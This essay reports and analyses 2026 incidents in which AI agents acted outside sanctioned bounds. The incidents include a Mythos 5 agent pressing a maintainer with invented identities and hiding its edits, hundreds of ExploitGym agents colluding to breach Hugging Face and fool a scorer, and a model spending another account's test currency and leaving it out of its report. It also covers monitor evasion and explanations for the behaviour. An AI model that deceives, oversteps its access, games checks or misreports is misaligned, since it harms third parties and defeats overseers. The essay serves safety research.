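In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

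Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds. AISI had given the agents internet access to download tools, but it hadn't told them what else they could or couldn't do online. AISI explains that such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. The omission left some room for misunderstanding about which websites an agent could use, but it is hard to see how an agent could take it as permission to trick a stranger.

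AISI's main explanation is that the agent kept looking for a way to finish a difficult task. Mistakes in the set-up sometimes made the task harder, because the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This resembles Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which the researchers closed off the harmless options. But in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the exercise, so the mistakes can't fully explain its behaviour.

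Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The five remaining models took none in 44 runs combined. Unsanctioned actions therefore occurred in 21 percent of Mythos 5's runs and 3 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. A single unusual run may therefore have made several others more likely.

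AISI is not yet certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The confusion is clearer in a separate test by the security company Irregular. Irregular told a model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it, and the fictional target shared its name with a real website. OpenAI reports that the model attacked the real site after mistaking it for part of the simulation. The attack was out of scope because nobody had authorised it, but it is poor evidence that the model was willing to leave its assigned channel, since it had good reason to think it was still inside.

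### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began on 7 July, when OpenAI researchers started launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a flag by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, and was told that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what happened next. It found that about 1,200 agents had begun communicating on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

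Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete, since an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check how they had obtained it. They set out to fool this scorer and hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show how it worked. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer, rather than to steal answers.

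OpenAI's scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have scored full marks with the flags they already had. The attack could not have improved their results, and it made sense only given what they believed about the scoring.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the benchmark's reference solutions. METR's account differs somewhat, and METR had better evidence about why the agents acted, because it had about 1,300 transcripts containing their reasoning, while Hugging Face's reconstruction traced their actions. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score on the test.

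METR's evidence also has weaknesses. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and far too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. METR noticed that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. About 5 percent of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others ran on an internal model that METR could not query. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the internal model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

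The agents' reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought the board's research into cheating would be useful, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some ran experiments for the group that risked ruining their own tasks, which would be surprising if they cared only about their own scores.

These agents may have had less to lose than it seems. Some agents tried to recruit others that had little of their computing budget left. They told one that it had already seen the answer illegitimately and so could no longer earn a valid score. A researcher also told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. They may have treated requests on the board as instructions, much as an office worker might act on a message from an unfamiliar colleague. Investigating this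 was outside METR's agreed scope.

### Someone else's test currency

In the third case, which did not involve a hacking exercise, an internal OpenAI research model was working on a cryptocurrency trading prototype as part of its training in June 2026. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model had to install programs on Sepolia, a test network whose currency has no real-world value. The model needed this currency to pay the network's fees but couldn't get any from the usual free sources. It gained access to an account that held enough but wasn't its own.

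The model's written reasoning included the question of whether using the money was ethical, and its conclusion was that the funds were worthless and effectively abandoned. The model then spent what the task required and finished it. Its final report left out where the money had come from.

Like the conjecture oracle that has qualms about taking other people's computers, the agent seems to have weighed the harm, but it judged the harm to be close to zero. That judgment was roughly right, so the case is weak evidence about whether the agent would have taken real money. OpenAI drew the narrower lesson that a model can substitute its own estimate of harm for the owner's permission. This could matter a great deal if the estimate is wrong.

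The model may have left the payment out of its report to hide it, or because it was reporting only the finished work. Either way, the people relying on the report had no reason to look into the payment, and OpenAI didn't discover the incident until 25 September, three months later.

A disclosure on 18 November fits the pattern less well. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that an OpenAI agent whose context had been reset wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts and sent no email. A forgotten restriction probably caused the deletions in Yue's inbox, but it wouldn't explain why an agent would write a program to spy on email.

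OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training models to resist prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in the text a model reads), but said it was uncertain. If so, the scripts were a side effect of safety training, and an agent can write a plan for going beyond its channel even when the plan serves neither its task nor any wider goal.

### Runs that stayed within bounds

In AISI's exercise, 112 of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action. The agents that misbehaved did not try to escape the secure environment or attack AISI's own systems. METR says OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents on ExploitGym. If that means at least 20,000, no more than about 6 percent used the message board and no more than about 3.5 percent joined the attack. But many of the rest may never have come across the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before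 the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined the attack. At least one agent examined the attack, judged it malicious and did not take part.

The known incidents are not enough to establish an overall rate. OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It published four more in October. The company rated two of the new incidents "critical" but had taken months to discover them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

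In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control in testing but had made only 27 public. No court has tested the allegations, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem. Nobody has published the number of comparable runs across these laboratories, so the available figures don't show how common the behaviour is.

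### Instrumental goals or task completion

One interpretation is that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted these incidents. An agent with an ordinary goal, such as passing a test, finds that information, access and cooperation from others would help, and it tries to get them. The agents on the message board did this on a large scale. They gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems, took control of somebody else's computing environment, and built tools for the whole group. These are resources in Bostrom's sense, and nobody had asked the agents to acquire them.

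The other interpretation is that the agents were just completing tasks, as their training had rewarded them for doing, in tests with too few restrictions. OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face an unintended byproduct of trying to solve the evaluations. AISI had disabled the models' filters against hacking and given them internet access, conditions that the public doesn't get.

Permissive conditions made these actions possible but don't explain why the agents chose them. AISI's agent was supposed to use the internet only to download tools, and it could have done so. *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (Insurance Journal, 2026) notes that other OpenAI agents cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that every frontier model AISI had recently tested for cheating did cheat.

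Training is a more promising explanation. OpenAI has said its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training as early as May, two months before the attack. If agents that used the boards scored better, training would have strengthened the habit, just as it strengthened lying in the chatbot that pretended to have booked a ticket. This remains a conjecture, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from METR's published account.

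The two interpretations overlap a good deal, because a habit learned in training may be what makes an agent take instrumentally useful steps. Explaining the Hugging Face attack as task completion does not refute Omohundro, since his chess-playing robot was also trying to complete its task. The disagreement, as with shutdown resistance, is over whether an agent seeks power only when doing so helps with its current task or has acquired a general tendency to seek it.

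So far the evidence favours the narrower tendency, which is to seek access for the sake of the task rather than for its own sake. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, although METR found that they had also reached private code and database records. One agent that had coordinated much of the board's work hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test's target programs. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection, whereas an agent that wanted access for its own sake would have had reason to continue. However, the agent's record ends soon afterwards.

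Self-preservation, the most famous of the predicted drives, also played little part. Some agents crashed or ended their own runs by running experiments for the group. This is consistent with Omohundro's argument, since survival is useful to an agent only if it still has something to achieve, and several of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of a valid score. But it is evidence against the agents having a general urge to keep running.

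A narrow tendency is only partly reassuring. The agent was just trying to get a flag, but that did not help the maintainer whom its invented people pressed for approval. The same tendency would also have wider effects if developers gave agents broader tasks, because more resources would be useful for those tasks.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An evaluator could repeat the exercises with tasks that agents can solve, a clear list of permitted uses of the internet, and credit for reporting that a task is impossible. If impossible tasks and vague rules caused the unsanctioned actions, those actions should almost disappear. AISI's runs suggest that some would remain, since some agents overstepped despite having the instructions they needed. ExploitGym's instructions were also explicit about the permitted method, but the agents looked for ways to make a forbidden method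 seem permitted.

Researchers could test more directly for a general tendency by removing the task's need for resources while leaving them within reach. They could give the cryptocurrency agent all the test currency it needed and see whether it still entered other people's accounts. They could also let an agent finish its task and see whether it kept accounts and access it no longer needed. An agent that sought resources only to complete its task should do neither. If agents kept collecting accounts and access they didn't need across many unrelated tasks, that would be good evidence of a general tendency.

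To find out what training contributed, researchers would need to compare versions of the same model. They could measure how often versions saved at different points in training overstep, then train copies on tasks where unsanctioned methods never improve the score. If overstepping rose with training in the original but stayed rare in the copies, the likely cause would be that training rewarded unsanctioned methods when they worked. If the copies overstepped just as often, it would be more likely that capable models can work out for themselves that such methods help, and will use them.

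The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to investigate what motives lie behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced them. Outside researchers could not do this in July, but by November OpenAI had agreed to give four outside organisations access to some of its internal resources. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists saved versions of models, source code and training data among these resources, and METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

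These experiments may become harder to interpret as models improve. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's own assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than the earlier GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. As in the shutdown tests, recognising a test could make misconduct either more or less likely. METR relied largely on the July agents' own statements in their reasoning to infer that they cared about the scorer. If a model revealed less of its reasoning, researchers would have to rely more on changing the task, the rules or the training and checking whether the behaviour changes.
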